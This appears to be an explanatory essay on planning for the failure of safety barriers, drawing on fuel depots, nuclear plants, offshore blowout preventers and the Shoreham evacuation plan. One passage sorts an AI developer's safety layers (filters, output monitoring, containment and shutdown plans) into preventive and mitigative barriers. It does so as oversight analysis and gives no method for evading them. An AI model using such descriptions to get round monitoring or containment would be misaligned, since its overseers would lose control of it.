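# Planning for the failure of safety barriers in high-hazard industries and at AI developers

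## What a safety barrier is, and what a plan for its failure must do

High-hazard industries such as oil, chemicals and nuclear power rely on safety barriers, which are devices, rules and human actions meant to keep a hazard from hurting people. Barriers sometimes fail, so these industries also write contingency plans, which arrange in advance the steps, people, equipment and authority needed when that happens. Such plans are hard to write well because the people writing them usually believe, often with good reason, that nobody will ever need them. Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now write similar plans in case the measures meant to keep their models from doing harm fail.

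Most of the vocabulary comes from industrial safety and can be explained with the example of a fuel tank. Suppose a pipeline is filling a large petrol tank at a depot. An operator watches the level on a gauge and shuts the inlet valve when the tank is nearly full. An independent switch near the rim shuts the valve automatically if the fuel reaches it. A concrete wall around the tank can hold spilled fuel, and the depot has a fire plan. This is a common example. *Standardization of barrier definitions*, a guide from the international association of oil and gas producers (IOGP), includes a tank overfill among its six worked examples, and the British guidance *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* has one appendix on automatic overfill protection and another on emergency planning.

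### Before and after the loss of control

The gauge and the switch are preventive barriers, which stop the overflow, while the wall and the fire plan are mitigative barriers, which limit the harm that follows it. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, surveyed how different industries used the word, found no common definition, and proposed one that covers both kinds: any physical or non-physical means "planned to prevent, control, or mitigate undesired events or accidents". Under this definition a barrier must be intended, so a dip in the ground that happens to catch the petrol doesn't count. It must also act directly. Testing the cut-off switch makes it more likely to work, but Sklet treats the testing as an influence on a barrier rather than a barrier itself.

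Hollnagel (2008), in *Risk plus barriers = safety?*, also distinguishes between physical, functional, symbolic and incorporeal barriers. At the depot, the wall is physical, the cut-off switch is functional because it makes further filling impossible, and a warning sign is symbolic because it works only if somebody reads and obeys it. An incorporeal barrier is not physically present where it is needed and depends on what people know. Most of a contingency plan is incorporeal, since on the night of the accident it works only as far as the staff remember it. Hollnagel adds that barriers of every kind are necessary but reactive, and cannot guarantee safety by themselves. Storing less petrol at the depot would reduce the need for all of them.

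Engineers draw the whole arrangement as a bow-tie. The knot in the middle is the loss of control, here petrol running over the rim. On the left are the causes (a stuck gauge, a distracted operator, a delivery too big for the remaining space), each joined to the knot by a line that passes through the preventive barriers. On the right, lines run from the knot through the mitigative barriers to the consequences, such as a vapour cloud, a fire or a polluted stream. Nobody is sure who invented the diagram. The Chemical Engineer's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* traces it to the cause-consequence diagrams of the 1970s and, tentatively, to David Gill of the chemical company ICI.

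The analyst chooses which event to place at the knot of the bow-tie diagram, and that choice determines whether a barrier counts as preventing the event or responding to it. Sklet's example is a system that shuts a process down when pressure gets too high. It prevents the event if the knot is a release, but responds to it if the knot is the overpressure. Another weakness is that the diagram shows a concrete wall and a written fire plan in the same way, as one box each on the right-hand side.

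James Reason, a British psychologist, explained how several barriers can fail together by comparing each barrier to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes are its weaknesses. Some holes are mistakes that people make in the moment. Others, which Reason called latent conditions, have been present in the design, maintenance or management for years. An accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

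If barriers fail independently, each extra one makes it much rarer for all of them to fail at once. But one cause can defeat several barriers together, as when a technician sets both the gauge and the switch wrongly on the same afternoon (engineers call this common-cause failure). A barrier can also cause damage itself. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, in which a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

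### The levels that assume failure

Nuclear engineers use a more exact scheme called defence in depth, which has several successive layers of protection so that one failure alone does not cause an accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear safety standards, divides the scheme into five levels. The descriptions below follow the IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), and the counterparts at the tank are approximate.

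| Level | Purpose in a nuclear plant | Counterpart at the fuel tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | A sound tank, and a delivery that fits the space in it |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | The gauge, and the operator who shuts the valve |
| 3 | Control accidents that the design allowed for | The independent switch, and the wall for a spill of the expected size |
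| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | Staff who lay foam on the petrol and keep sparks away from it |
| 5 | Limit the harm from a large release outside the plant | The public fire service, and evacuation of the neighbours |

Levels 4 and 5 are planned on the assumption that prevention has failed. They deal with events beyond an installation's design basis, which is the set of events that rules require it to withstand. The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is slightly blurred. IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) sets out two interpretations. Once an accident has gone beyond the design basis, measures to keep the core from melting belong to level 3 under one interpretation and level 4 under the other.

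The IAEA's 1996 report puts prevention first because a plant behaves less predictably once something has gone wrong, so whatever the staff do then tends to work less well. The report also accepts looser standards for the later levels. Designers make cautious assumptions at levels 1 to 3 but rely increasingly on best estimates at levels 4 and 5, and measures against events estimated to be rare generally have to meet less stringent rules than the main safety systems. The equipment and procedures for the worst accidents may therefore get the least scrutiny. There is a case for this, since an operator cannot build against every conceivable event to the same standard.

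The IAEA does not accept low likelihood as a reason to have no plan. Nothing can guarantee that conditions worse than the design basis will not occur, and even where operators expect the earlier levels to hold, it would be "inconsistent with defence in depth to dismiss off-site emergency plans". Good accident management is also no excuse for a badly designed plant.

### What a contingency plan is, and what it is not

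The 2024 IAEA report repeats a principle that comes close to defining a plan for a barrier's failure. Operators must develop accident management procedures in advance, and these must give them the means to regain control and mitigate any harm.

For the tank, that means a document in which the shift supervisor can look up which valve to close by hand if the automatic one sticks, who lays the foam, which road to block and how far to keep vehicles from the vapour. An emergency call-out list has the telephone numbers needed to summon the fire service and the duty manager, but it doesn't cover what they will do when they arrive. A business continuity plan keeps the company trading, for instance by loading its lorries at another depot, and it can succeed even while the tank burns. A recovery plan covers the clean-up, repairs and reopening, after the harm is done. Because all four can be kept in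 one binder, it is easy to mistake a binder that holds only the other three for a contingency plan.

An AI developer's safety layers can also be sorted into preventive and mitigative, though more of them are borderline cases. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists processes that surround a model, including input filters, output monitoring, identity checks on users, red-teaming (people attack the system to find its weaknesses) and incident response protocols, but does not sort them this way. Suppose the knot of the bow-tie is the moment when a harmful output or action gets outside the developer's systems. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, is then preventive, as are misuse filters, identity checks, isolated test environments, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief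 could copy and run). Monitoring is preventive if it blocks an action before it takes effect and mitigative if it only raises an alarm afterwards. Incident response is mitigative, and so is a containment plan, the developer's advance procedure for restricting or shutting down a model that is acting outside its limits. Red-teaming is not a barrier under Sklet's rule about directness. If the knot is instead the earlier moment when a model first attempts something forbidden, the isolated environment becomes mitigative, because it limits the consequences of that attempt.

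### Five tests of adequacy

We devised the following five tests to judge a fuel depot, a reactor and an AI developer by the same criteria. Each is similar to an idea in the literature on barriers, but no regulator or standard sets them as a group.

1. Does the plan start from the barrier having failed?
2. Would its people and equipment survive whatever broke the barrier?
3. Can they act before the harm is done?
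4. Does a named person have authority to act at a stated trigger?
5. Has the organisation tried the plan under realistic conditions?

A plan for the failure of a petrol tank's safety barriers should start with petrol already running down the side of the tank while the gauge in the control room shows a normal level. A plan that starts with "when the high-level alarm sounds, close the inlet valve" is inadequate because it assumes the alarm works. Planners don't need to know why the gauge stuck, just as, in an example from Dulac, Marais and Leveson, ships can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting every cause of a sinking. This answers the objection that nobody can plan for an accident they did not foresee.

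The cause of an accident does matter, though, when it also disables the response. A ship that leans badly to one side, for example, may be unable to lower half its lifeboats. The IAEA's 1996 report warns that a fire, a flood or an earthquake can both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it. At the depot, the plan depends on where the fire pumps stand and what powers them. They will supply no water if the power cut that froze the gauge also stops them, or if the pump house is close enough to the tank for an explosion to wreck it. An accident can also disable the people a plan relies on, such as a lone operator who is too badly injured to close a valve. Sklet uses the term "robustness" for the ability to withstand the loads of an accident and still function.

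A plan that looks sound can fail on timing without anyone noticing. Sklet counts a barrier's response time from the moment something happens that should have activated the barrier, whether or not anybody has seen it. For a system that drenches a fire, the response time ends when the water arrives in the specified amount, though the fire may burn on for some time after that.

Some invented round numbers illustrate this for the tank. Suppose the pipeline delivers 10 cubic metres a minute, and 60 cubic metres of space remain when the level passes the dead switch. The petrol reaches the rim in six minutes. If the plan depends on an operator who walks past every half hour, needs five minutes to reach the hand valve and takes two to close it, the valve may shut 37 minutes after the switch should have acted. By then petrol has been overflowing for 31 minutes, and about 310 cubic metres have spilled.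 If instead a vapour detector beside the tank raises the alarm a minute after the overflow begins, and a remote-controlled valve closes in two more, the spill is 30 cubic metres. Neither amount is safe, since the vapour can meet a spark at any moment, but only the second plan has a fair chance of closing the valve before that happens. Overflows can last as long as the one in the first plan. When a tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot north of London in 2005, the overfilling went on for about forty minutes, according to EHS Journal's *Buncefield Process Safety Report*. Staff at a reactor usually have more time. The IAEA observes that most faults take a relatively long time to grow into severe accidents, which in principle lets the staff diagnose the plant and restore what has failed.

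Someone must also be free to stop the delivery. Shutting the valve holds up a pipeline and perhaps another company's fuel, and an operator who turns out to be wrong will have to account for the cost. Dulac and colleagues note that managers often declare safety the primary goal while pressure to raise production or meet deadlines pushes employees to bend the rules. A plan under which "management will consider suspending the delivery in a serious incident" therefore fails the test of authority, because it names nobody and people can argue about what "serious" means while the petrol keeps flowing. A plan under which "the shift supervisor stops the delivery, without asking anyone, if the gauge has not moved for ten minutes" passes. The plan can name a post instead of a person, provided somebody fills that post at all hours. The trigger must be something staff can still observe after the barrier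 has failed, such as a gauge that doesn't move during a delivery.

The IAEA expects operators and authorities to exercise both on-site and off-site emergency plans periodically. How much an exercise proves depends on its conditions. A drill at the depot on a weekday morning, with the full staff present and warned in advance, mostly shows that people can follow written instructions. A harder exercise would take place at night, with the smallest permitted crew, a gauge that falsely reads normal and one pump out of service, and would time how long the valve takes to close. The crew could fail this exercise, so passing it is better evidence that the plan works. It would still leave the response to a real petrol fire untested, because no depot will start one for practice.

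A plan that satisfies a rule or an audience but fails most of the five tests is a formal plan. The sociologist Lee Clarke uses the harsher term "fantasy document" for a plan that reassures its readers but that nobody could carry out. Counting failed tests is crude, because failing just one can be enough to make a plan ineffective. If the valve closes half an hour too late, it hardly matters that the supervisor had full authority to close it. Outsiders often see only a published summary, and can then conclude only that nothing shows the plan would pass, which is a weaker finding than that it would fail.

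## Risk calculations and reliability data

Before an organisation plans for the failure of all its safety barriers, an analyst usually estimates how often that would happen. The estimate tends to be very low, and managers can use it to justify spending little on the plan. It is low mainly because the analyst has assumed that the barriers fail independently. Analysts can check this assumption against test records and a few real emergencies.

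### Multiplying the barriers together

Companies in the process industries often make the estimate with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). It became the usual method for British fuel depots after the Buncefield explosion. UKOPA (2008), the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, reports in a draft paper that a task group proposed LOPA as the common way to decide how reliable a tank's overfill protection must be. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* has an appendix on applying LOPA to an overflowing tank.

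The analyst picks one accident, such as a vapour cloud from an overfilled tank, and estimates how often an event occurs that would cause it if no barrier worked. The analyst then lists the barriers that could each stop the accident on their own, and assigns each one a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when needed. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the triggering event by all these probabilities and compares the result with a target the company set in advance. If the result is at or below the target, the company files the analysis. If it is higher, the company has to add a barrier or make an existing one more reliable.

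Take the petrol tank again, with invented numbers. About once in ten years a delivery is too big for the space left in the tank. The operator, the independent switch, and the vapour detector with its remote valve can each keep it from turning into a large vapour cloud. Suppose that each of the three fails once in 100 demands. The frequency with which all of them fail is then

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ a year,

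or once in ten million years. The inputs are ordinary numbers that staff could roughly check against a few decades of the depot's records. Nobody could ever check the product that way, so confidence in it rests on the multiplication, and the multiplication is valid only if a failure of one barrier makes a failure of the next no more likely.

### Adding a shared cause

Common-cause failure breaks that condition. The shared cause need not even lie within one organisation, since several AI developers, for example, can rely on the same test contractor. The simplest way to put a shared cause into the arithmetic is the beta-factor model. The analyst assumes that a fraction β of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all the barriers together, and that the rest are independent. For three barriers that each fail with probability q, the chance that all three fail is approximately

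((1 − β) × q)³ + β × q.

With q at 0.01 and β at 5%, the independent part is about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷ and the shared part is 5 × 10⁻⁴. At one demand every ten years, the shared part contributes 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The independent part adds almost nothing to this, and the total is 500 times higher than before.

| | Barriers fail independently | 5% of failures disable all three |
|---|---|---|
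| One site | 10⁻⁷ a year (once in 10 million years) | 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year (once in 20,000 years) |
| 1,000 similar sites | 10⁻⁴ a year (once in 10,000 years) | 0.05 a year (once in 20 years) |
| Chance of at least one accident at the 1,000 sites in 40 years | 0.4% | 86% |

A depot manager would probably react the same way to either figure for one site, since both are far longer than a career. For a regulator responsible for all 1,000 sites, one figure means that an accident will almost certainly never happen, and the other means about two accidents in 40 years.

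Adding a fourth barrier of the same quality would cut the estimate that assumes independent failures to 10⁻⁹. If the shared cause also disables the fourth barrier, the estimate that includes this cause stays at 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the company has paid for a barrier that does little to reduce the real risk. Finding and removing half of the shared causes would halve the real risk but hardly change the estimate that assumes independence.

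The model is crude, because a real shared cause may disable two barriers and leave the third working. An operator, a switch and a vapour detector also probably have fewer weaknesses in common than three identical switches would. Analysts commonly set β between about 1% and 10% for duplicated equipment, so 5% is a mid-range assumption rather than a measurement of this tank. But even at 1%, the result would be 10⁻⁵ a year, which is 100 times the figure calculated for independent barriers.

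### How a small number becomes a planning rule

Planners need some way to decide which accidents to leave out. In the oil and chemical industries, they often limit the plan to "credible" scenarios, which some companies define by a frequency and others leave to the planners' judgement. In nuclear power, the design basis serves much the same purpose for a plant's equipment. Some accidents beyond it are described as "practically eliminated", which in the IAEA's usage means that they are physically impossible or that designers can say with high confidence that they are extremely unlikely. Physical impossibility does not depend on a probability estimate, since a tank that holds no petrol cannot overflow with petrol. A claim that an accident is extremely unlikely, however, may rest on a chain of multiplications like the one above. Western European nuclear regulators therefore do not accept a probability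 below some cut-off as sufficient proof by itself.

Suppose the depot's owner plans only for accidents likelier than one in a million (10⁻⁶) a year. At 10⁻⁷, the vapour cloud's probability is a tenth of that threshold, so the owner leaves it out. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ it would be 50 times the threshold, and the owner would include it. Without a plan, nobody orders foam for the vapour cloud, decides who may stop the pipeline, or practises the response at night, and this lack of preparation looks like the result of analysis. Japan's guidance before 2011 allowed this kind of exclusion by letting designers disregard long power cuts.

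Which accidents the cut-off excludes also depends on how finely the analyst divides them. If the same vapour cloud can form in 100 ways, each with a frequency of 9 × 10⁻⁷ a year, each falls below the limit of 10⁻⁶ a year, but their combined frequency is 9 × 10⁻⁵ a year. A plan that assumes the barrier has failed avoids this problem because it covers all 100 at once.

### When a plan is worth its cost

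In its simplest form the economic test is

probability of the accident × harm that the plan would avoid > cost of the plan,

with the probability and the cost both taken per year. Say that a good plan would avoid £1 billion of harm in a large explosion and costs £20,000 a year in equipment, training and drills. At 10⁻⁷ a year the plan is worth £100 a year, and a manager who declined to pay for it would seem prudent. At 5 × 10⁻⁵ it is worth £50,000 a year and easily pays for itself.

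The plan breaks even if the probability of the accident is £20,000 divided by £1 billion, or one in 50,000 a year. The manager only needs to know whether the true probability is below that. A manager who is unsure which of the two models is right can average them. Giving a 5% chance to the model with the shared cause raises the expected frequency to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ a year, some 26 times the independent estimate, and makes the plan worth about £2,600 a year. That would not justify spending the full £20,000, but it would justify a plan that avoided as much harm for less than £2,600 a year. For the full plan to break even, the manager would have to give the shared cause a chance of at least about 40%.

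The harm avoided is the other unreliable number in the test. Analysts can easily enter the whole cost of an explosion when they should enter only the part the plan would prevent. A plan that nobody could carry out prevents no harm, so it isn't worth any expense, however likely the explosion is. Under British safety law, an operator may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so a plan that costs slightly more than its expected benefit would normally still be required.

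### Blowout preventers

Offshore drilling has some of the best public data on a critical safety barrier that is rarely needed in an emergency. This barrier, the blowout preventer, is a stack of valves and rams on top of a well. When oil, gas or water flows into the well from the rock (a "kick"), the crew closes the preventer around the drill pipe. One of its rams, the blind shear ram, can cut the pipe and seal the well.

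*Reliability of Subsea BOP Systems for Deepwater Application, Phase II DW* (Holand, 1999) uses the daily drilling reports of 83 deepwater wells that 26 rigs drilled in the US Gulf of Mexico in 1997 and 1998. Blowout preventers spent 4,009 days on those wells and had 117 failures, or one every 34 days. *Reliability of Deepwater Subsea BOP Systems and Well Kicks* (Holand and Awan, 2012) repeats the analysis for 259 wells begun between 2007 and 2009 and reports 156 failures in 15,056 days, or one every 97 days. The later study relied mainly on weekly reports, which leave out many minor faults, so part of the improvement may be due to less complete records. Holand and Awan still believe that the equipment had become more reliable.

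In these studies, a failure means that one component failed, and usually another component could do the same job. About half of the 156 failures occurred before the preventer had passed its installation test and begun to serve as a barrier. Some of the later failures were alarming. On one well, the connection between the preventer and the wellhead leaked during a test, and Holand and Awan judge that a kick at that moment would probably have become a blowout.

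Holand and Awan used such records to calculate how often a modern blowout preventer would fail to close in a kick. They found one case of a ram failing to close in 77,264 ram-days of service. If a crew tests the ram every seven days, a hidden fault will be present for half that time, on average, before the crew finds it. The chance that the ram is faulty at a random moment, which is its probability of failure on demand, is therefore about (1 ÷ 77,264) × 7 ÷ 2, or one in 22,000. This estimate rests on a single failure, and Holand and Awan's confidence limits for the average time between such failures run from about 16,000 days to 1.5 million.

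They combined many such numbers in a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures can add up to a system failure, and arrived at a failure probability of 0.13% per kick, or about one failure in 770 kicks. They assumed that components fail independently, that the crew notices the kick in reasonable time, and that the preventer has no known fault when the kick begins. They left out blowouts through the drill pipe and emergencies in which a rig drifts off position. They disclosed all this, warned that the method is too optimistic for duplicated components that crews test at the same time, and advised readers to use the figures mainly to compare designs. Some of their other assumptions were pessimistic. For example, they assumed that the preventer's rubber ring could not seal an empty hole, because nobody had tried it in some 750 wells.

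Experience can't confirm a figure as low as 0.13%. The study covered 81 kicks, and even if there had been no failures, that would show only that the chance of failure is probably below 4%.

The same reports allow a rough check on independence. Deepwater preventers have two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, so the crew can operate the preventer through one if the other fails. Holand and Awan list the failures in which a pod lost all its functions while the preventer was serving as a barrier, and include the counts from Holand's two earlier studies.

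| Period of drilling | Failures that disabled one pod | Failures that disabled both pods |
|---|---|---|
| 1992–1996 | 7 | 5 |
| 1997–1998 | 4 | 1 |
| 2007–2009 | 9 | 1 |

Across the three studies, seven of 27 failures (26%) disabled both pods. The share fell from five in 12 to one in ten, but there were too few failures to tell how much of the fall was due to chance. Two pods of the same make on the same seabed also have far more in common than a switch and a human operator. Still, engineers duplicated this equipment on purpose, and the share of failures that disabled both pods was above 5% in all three periods.

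Blowout preventers appear much less reliable in real emergencies. Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian risk consultancy, examined records of about 15,000 wells drilled off North America and in the North Sea between 1980 and 2006. According to a press account quoted in Daily Kos (2011), it found 11 cases in which crews on deepwater rigs had lost control of a well and then activated the preventer. They regained control in six cases and failed in five, a failure rate of 45%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 17% and 77%.

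If each of those activations had carried a 0.13% chance of failure, five failures in 11 would have been almost impossible, so the two figures must describe different situations. Holand and Awan calculated the chance for an ordinary kick that the crew notices in time. The consultancy counted only wells that were already out of control, where high flow, damage or delay may have made the preventer more likely to fail. This difference doesn't make either figure wrong, but a contingency plan is for wells that are already out of control, so a planner who uses the 0.13% is relying on a figure for the easier case. POGO's *When All Hell Breaks Loose* notes that the preventer at Macondo in 2010 also met conditions that its design did not allow for.

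Records of other emergencies are even sparser. Holand and Awan found two occasions on which a rig lost its position and the crew had to disconnect quickly, and both times the ram cut the pipe and sealed the well. In the wells of 1992–1996, a ram had failed to cut the pipe in the same kind of emergency. They also estimated that an acoustic backup, which lets a crew operate the preventer by sound signals through the water, would lower the chance of failure from 0.130% to 0.097% if it worked nine times in ten. Midé Technology (2010) searched a database of 573 blowouts since 1955 and found only one in which such a backup was available. The backup failed because the rig lost power and the fixed transmitter stopped working. One case is weak evidence of how often the backup works, and a list of blowouts would omit the wells that it saved. The cause of this failure still matters, because a loss of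 power on the rig is the kind of event in which a crew would need the backup.

### Norway's yearly tests

The Norwegian offshore regulator, Havtil, collects the results of routine barrier tests from every production operator on the Norwegian shelf. Its latest report, Havtil (2026), covers 2025. The failure shares below are averages that weight each installation equally, however many tests it ran.

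| Barrier | Installations testing | Average tests per installation | Average share of tests failed | Industry norm | Installations above the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detectors | 73 | 452 | 0.2% | 1% | 3 |
| Gas detectors | 73 | 238 | 0.5% | 1% | 10 |
| Emergency shutdown valves on risers | 70 | 19 | 1.6% | 1% | 9 |
| Blowdown valves | 65 | 50 | 1.4% | 1% | 20 |
| Deluge valves | 73 | 27 | 1.2% | 1% | 12 |
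| Fire pumps (starting) | 61 | 83 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 8 |
| Blowout preventers | 20 | 146 | 0.6% | none | – |

Individually these are good results, and they suggest that the 1% in the tank example is reasonable for a single well-maintained barrier. The three kinds of valve that missed the norm all operate after a leak has started. A riser valve shuts off the pipe that would feed a fire, a blowdown valve vents gas from the plant, and a deluge valve releases water.

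Adding preventive barriers in a row lowers the risk because any one of them can stop the accident. An emergency response, however, often needs all its parts to work, so each added part raises the chance that something goes wrong. Suppose a gas leak calls on one gas detector, one riser valve, one blowdown valve, one deluge valve and one fire pump, each as reliable as the Norwegian average. The chance that at least one of them fails is about 5%, even with no shared cause of failure. One fault may not ruin the response, but planners should expect to meet one in about every 20 emergencies.

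The averages also obscure poor performers. An installation that tests its riser valves 19 times a year will record a failure rate of either zero or more than 5%, so some of the nine above the norm in 2025 may have been unlucky. Luck is a weaker explanation for the long-run averages, which have exceeded the norm at 33 installations for riser valves since 2007 and at 43 for blowdown valves since 2005. Havtil also reports that the total backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. The backlog for safety-critical equipment fell somewhat, although several installations had not kept to their own schedules for maintaining it. Late maintenance is a plausible shared cause of valve failures, because the same short-staffed crew looks after all the valves.

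### Emergency generators, and why a test is easier than an emergency

When a nuclear plant loses its connection to the grid, diesel generators have to start, take the electrical load and keep running for as long as the outage lasts. Idaho National Laboratory's *Enhanced Component Performance Study* tracks their performance at US plants from 1998 to 2022. For the main emergency generators, the probabilities of failing to start and of failing when first loaded both declined over the most recent ten years.

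A backup generator has to keep running after it starts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a generator fails to start five times in 1,000 and, once running, breaks down on average every 1,000 hours. The chance of failure would be about 0.6% in a one-hour test, 2.9% in a 24-hour power cut and 7.4% in a three-day one. Accurate records of short tests can therefore be a poor guide to performance in a long emergency. The portable backup equipment at US plants seldom runs for more than an hour in tests.

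Analysts have tried to measure how differently equipment performs in tests and in real demands. INEL, the predecessor of Idaho National Laboratory, compared generator records, including failures in unplanned demands, with the risk assessments of 44 plants with 97 generators. The laboratory's *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (2014) analysed failures in unplanned demands separately from failures in all demands. But real demands are rare. Norway had five hydrocarbon leaks above 0.1 kilograms a second in 2025, compared with roughly 17,000 tests of gas detectors.

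Tests probably overstate how reliable the equipment would be in an emergency. Crews usually test one item at a time in calm conditions, so they learn little about how a single fire or power cut would affect all of them. A test may also be less demanding than an emergency. On the main Norwegian production valves, 0.3% of closure tests failed but 0.9% of leak tests did, so a valve that shuts on command may still let gas through. Crews also start tests deliberately, whereas in a kick they first have to notice that something is wrong.

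Testing is still worthwhile. Bureau of Transportation Statistics (2024) reported 994 failures of well-control equipment in the Gulf of Mexico in 2019. Crews found 84.7% of them during maintenance, inspection and testing, when they could still fix the equipment. The other 150 or so were found during drilling and other operations.

Simple failure counts poorly describe the kind of fault that occurred at the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant in Maryland. Both emergency generators for one reactor failed when needed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Near Miss at Calvert Cliffs* reports that one had started and reached its proper speed, but a broken switch indicated a speed of zero, so the protection system shut down a healthy engine. The reactor core was not damaged because other electrical circuits still had power. If each generator failed independently once in 100 demands, both would be expected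 to fail together only once in 10,000 demands.

### Whether analysts already allow for dependence

Risk analysts have a fair reply to much of this. They invented the beta-factor model, nuclear risk assessments routinely include common-cause failures, and under the rules of LOPA, an analyst may not count two barriers separately if one fault can disable both. Holand and Awan treated components as independent, but even their fault tree includes an event in which both control pods fail together. On this view, the figure of 10⁻⁷ for the tank is bad work that a competent reviewer would reject.

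The reply describes the method correctly, but companies do not always follow it well. The British fuel industry had good reason to follow it carefully after Buncefield, when the danger was fresh and regulators were watching, yet UKOPA's draft reports that the authorities found fundamental errors in a sample of the new assessments. The regulator's own laboratory then reviewed the industry's studies in more depth, and Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) described that work in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. Reviewers in this period raised problems that included poor data and inconsistent treatment of links between the event that starts an accident and the barriers meant to stop it.

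Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated a petrol overfill in a unit that recovers vapour at fuel terminals. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) reports that the overfill protection was not independent of the ordinary control system, so when the control system failed, the protection failed with it. An analyst working from a list of equipment could have counted two barriers and multiplied their failure probabilities, even though β was 100% for this fault because it disabled both.

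LOPA also either counts a barrier as independent, and gives it the full factor of 100, or doesn't count it at all. The method doesn't easily handle two barriers that are mostly independent but share a maintenance crew, which is probably the usual situation. Deferred repairs raise the same difficulty. Holand and Awan note that the US regulator sometimes let a rig go on drilling with a failed component because another could do its job. Each of those decisions may have been sensible, but until the fault was repaired, the rig had less redundancy than in the calculation.

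An analyst could report how large β would have to be to change the decision, instead of using a low probability as a reason for having no plan. For the £20,000 plan at the fuel depot, β would have to be about 2%. To show from records that fewer than 2% of barrier failures have a shared cause, the depot would need to see about 150 failures, none of them with a shared cause. A depot that tests three barriers every month, each of which fails once in 100 demands, would take more than 400 years to record that many failures.

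## Why organisations write plans they could not carry out

An organisation may have no plan because it considers the risk low. *Evacuation planning for Lilco's Shoreham plant* (Zorpette, 1987) reports that American nuclear plants had no standard plan for moving nearby residents until 1979, because a leak bad enough to require one seemed too unlikely. It is harder to explain why organisations write long, detailed plans that nobody could carry out. Sociologists have looked for the answer in how a plan benefits an organisation before any accident happens.

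### Clarke's argument

*Mission Improbable*, Clarke's 1999 book on fantasy documents, starts with organisations whose activities could cause a disaster of a kind nobody has experienced. Regulators, courts and neighbours still expect these organisations to show that they could cope. If an organisation admitted it had no idea how, people would have reason to ask why it should be allowed to continue. Managers therefore plan even when, as Guillén (2001) puts it in a review of the book, virtually everyone involved can see that the task is improbable.

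The book distinguishes risk from uncertainty. People face a risk when they have enough experience to estimate how often something happens and how bad it will be, and uncertainty when they don't. A plan that specifies 300 buses and a nine-hour evacuation makes an uncertain event look like a risk that somebody has measured and accepted. Guillén regards this idea as perhaps the book's main contribution.

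Planners get the numbers by likening the unknown event to a familiar one, which Clarke calls claiming an "affinity". An electricity company knows how to repair its lines after storms because it does so every year, so it uses the same plan for a reactor accident. The two events are partly alike, since both need crews, radios and shelters. But storm crews mostly work after the wind has dropped, and they don't usually have to choose between staying at their posts and getting their own children out. Clarke doubts that all emergency workers would stay at their posts in a nuclear accident.

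Planners had even less experience of nuclear war. *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* (Oakes, 1993) describes how American civil defence officials of the late 1940s had to prepare the public for a Soviet attack when no enemy had bombed American cities, even in the Second World War. Clarke's oddest case is the US Postal Service's plan for the aftermath of such an attack. It set out the lines of command, the successors to officials who had died and the available transport. When a congressional committee examined the plan in the early 1980s, members asked which survivors would be able to write letters or pay bills. The plan was detailed on matters the Postal Service understood, such as staffing and transport, but did not adequately address whether there would be any post.

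In the last step of Clarke's argument, the plan leads outsiders to believe that experts are in charge, and eventually the organisation's own staff believe it too. Clarke describes these plans as the product of conflict among companies, regulators, local governments, courts, consultants and protest groups, not as a trick by a few executives.

The claim about staff is the weakest part of the argument. Guillén points out that Clarke sometimes treats fantasy documents as having no effect on daily work, but elsewhere says they make organisations less vigilant and weaken prevention. Guillén suspects they do weaken prevention, but wants better evidence. Both of Clarke's claims could be true in one company if operators never open the plan, while a director who knows only that it exists cuts the maintenance budget.

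### The Shoreham evacuation plan

Clarke's cases include the evacuation plan for Shoreham, a nuclear plant that the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built in Suffolk County, east of New York City. To get a full-power licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), LILCO needed an emergency plan and an exercise to test it. In filings with the NRC, LILCO said it had worked with the county on emergency planning for about ten years. According to another NRC filing, that cooperation ended on 17 February 1983, when the county legislature rejected both LILCO's plan and the county's own draft on the grounds that neither would protect residents.

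LILCO then planned to manage without the county and set up a response organisation made up mainly of its own employees. Opponents complained to the NRC that LILCO intended to clear the roads with 12 tow trucks and line trucks, even though traffic jams would cause cars to run out of petrol and block the way. As an invented example, suppose 40,000 cars set out and a truck takes half an hour to move each one that breaks down. If one car in 1,000 breaks down, 12 trucks need less than two hours to move them all, but if one in 200 does, they need more than eight. LILCO could not have learned from storms which rate to expect.

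LILCO's plan also named people to do jobs they had no legal authority to do. Suffolk County's *Resolution No. 1255-1985* (1985) objected that private employees would be carrying out governmental functions. A state judge had already ruled in February 1985 that New York law prohibited some of the acts in the plan, and an appeal court agreed two years later, according to a filing with the NRC.

The federal agencies scheduled an exercise for 13 February 1986. *Shoreham Nuclear Plant* (Roberts, 1986), a White House memorandum filed with letters from the agencies, explains that federal employees were to stand in for the absent state and county officials. The county responded by making it a crime to play such a role. The stand-ins could have tested little in any case. According to the agencies' letters, they were not to make decisions, take command or deal with the public. Observers could check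 the facilities and communications, but they could not learn how the real county police or real drivers would behave.

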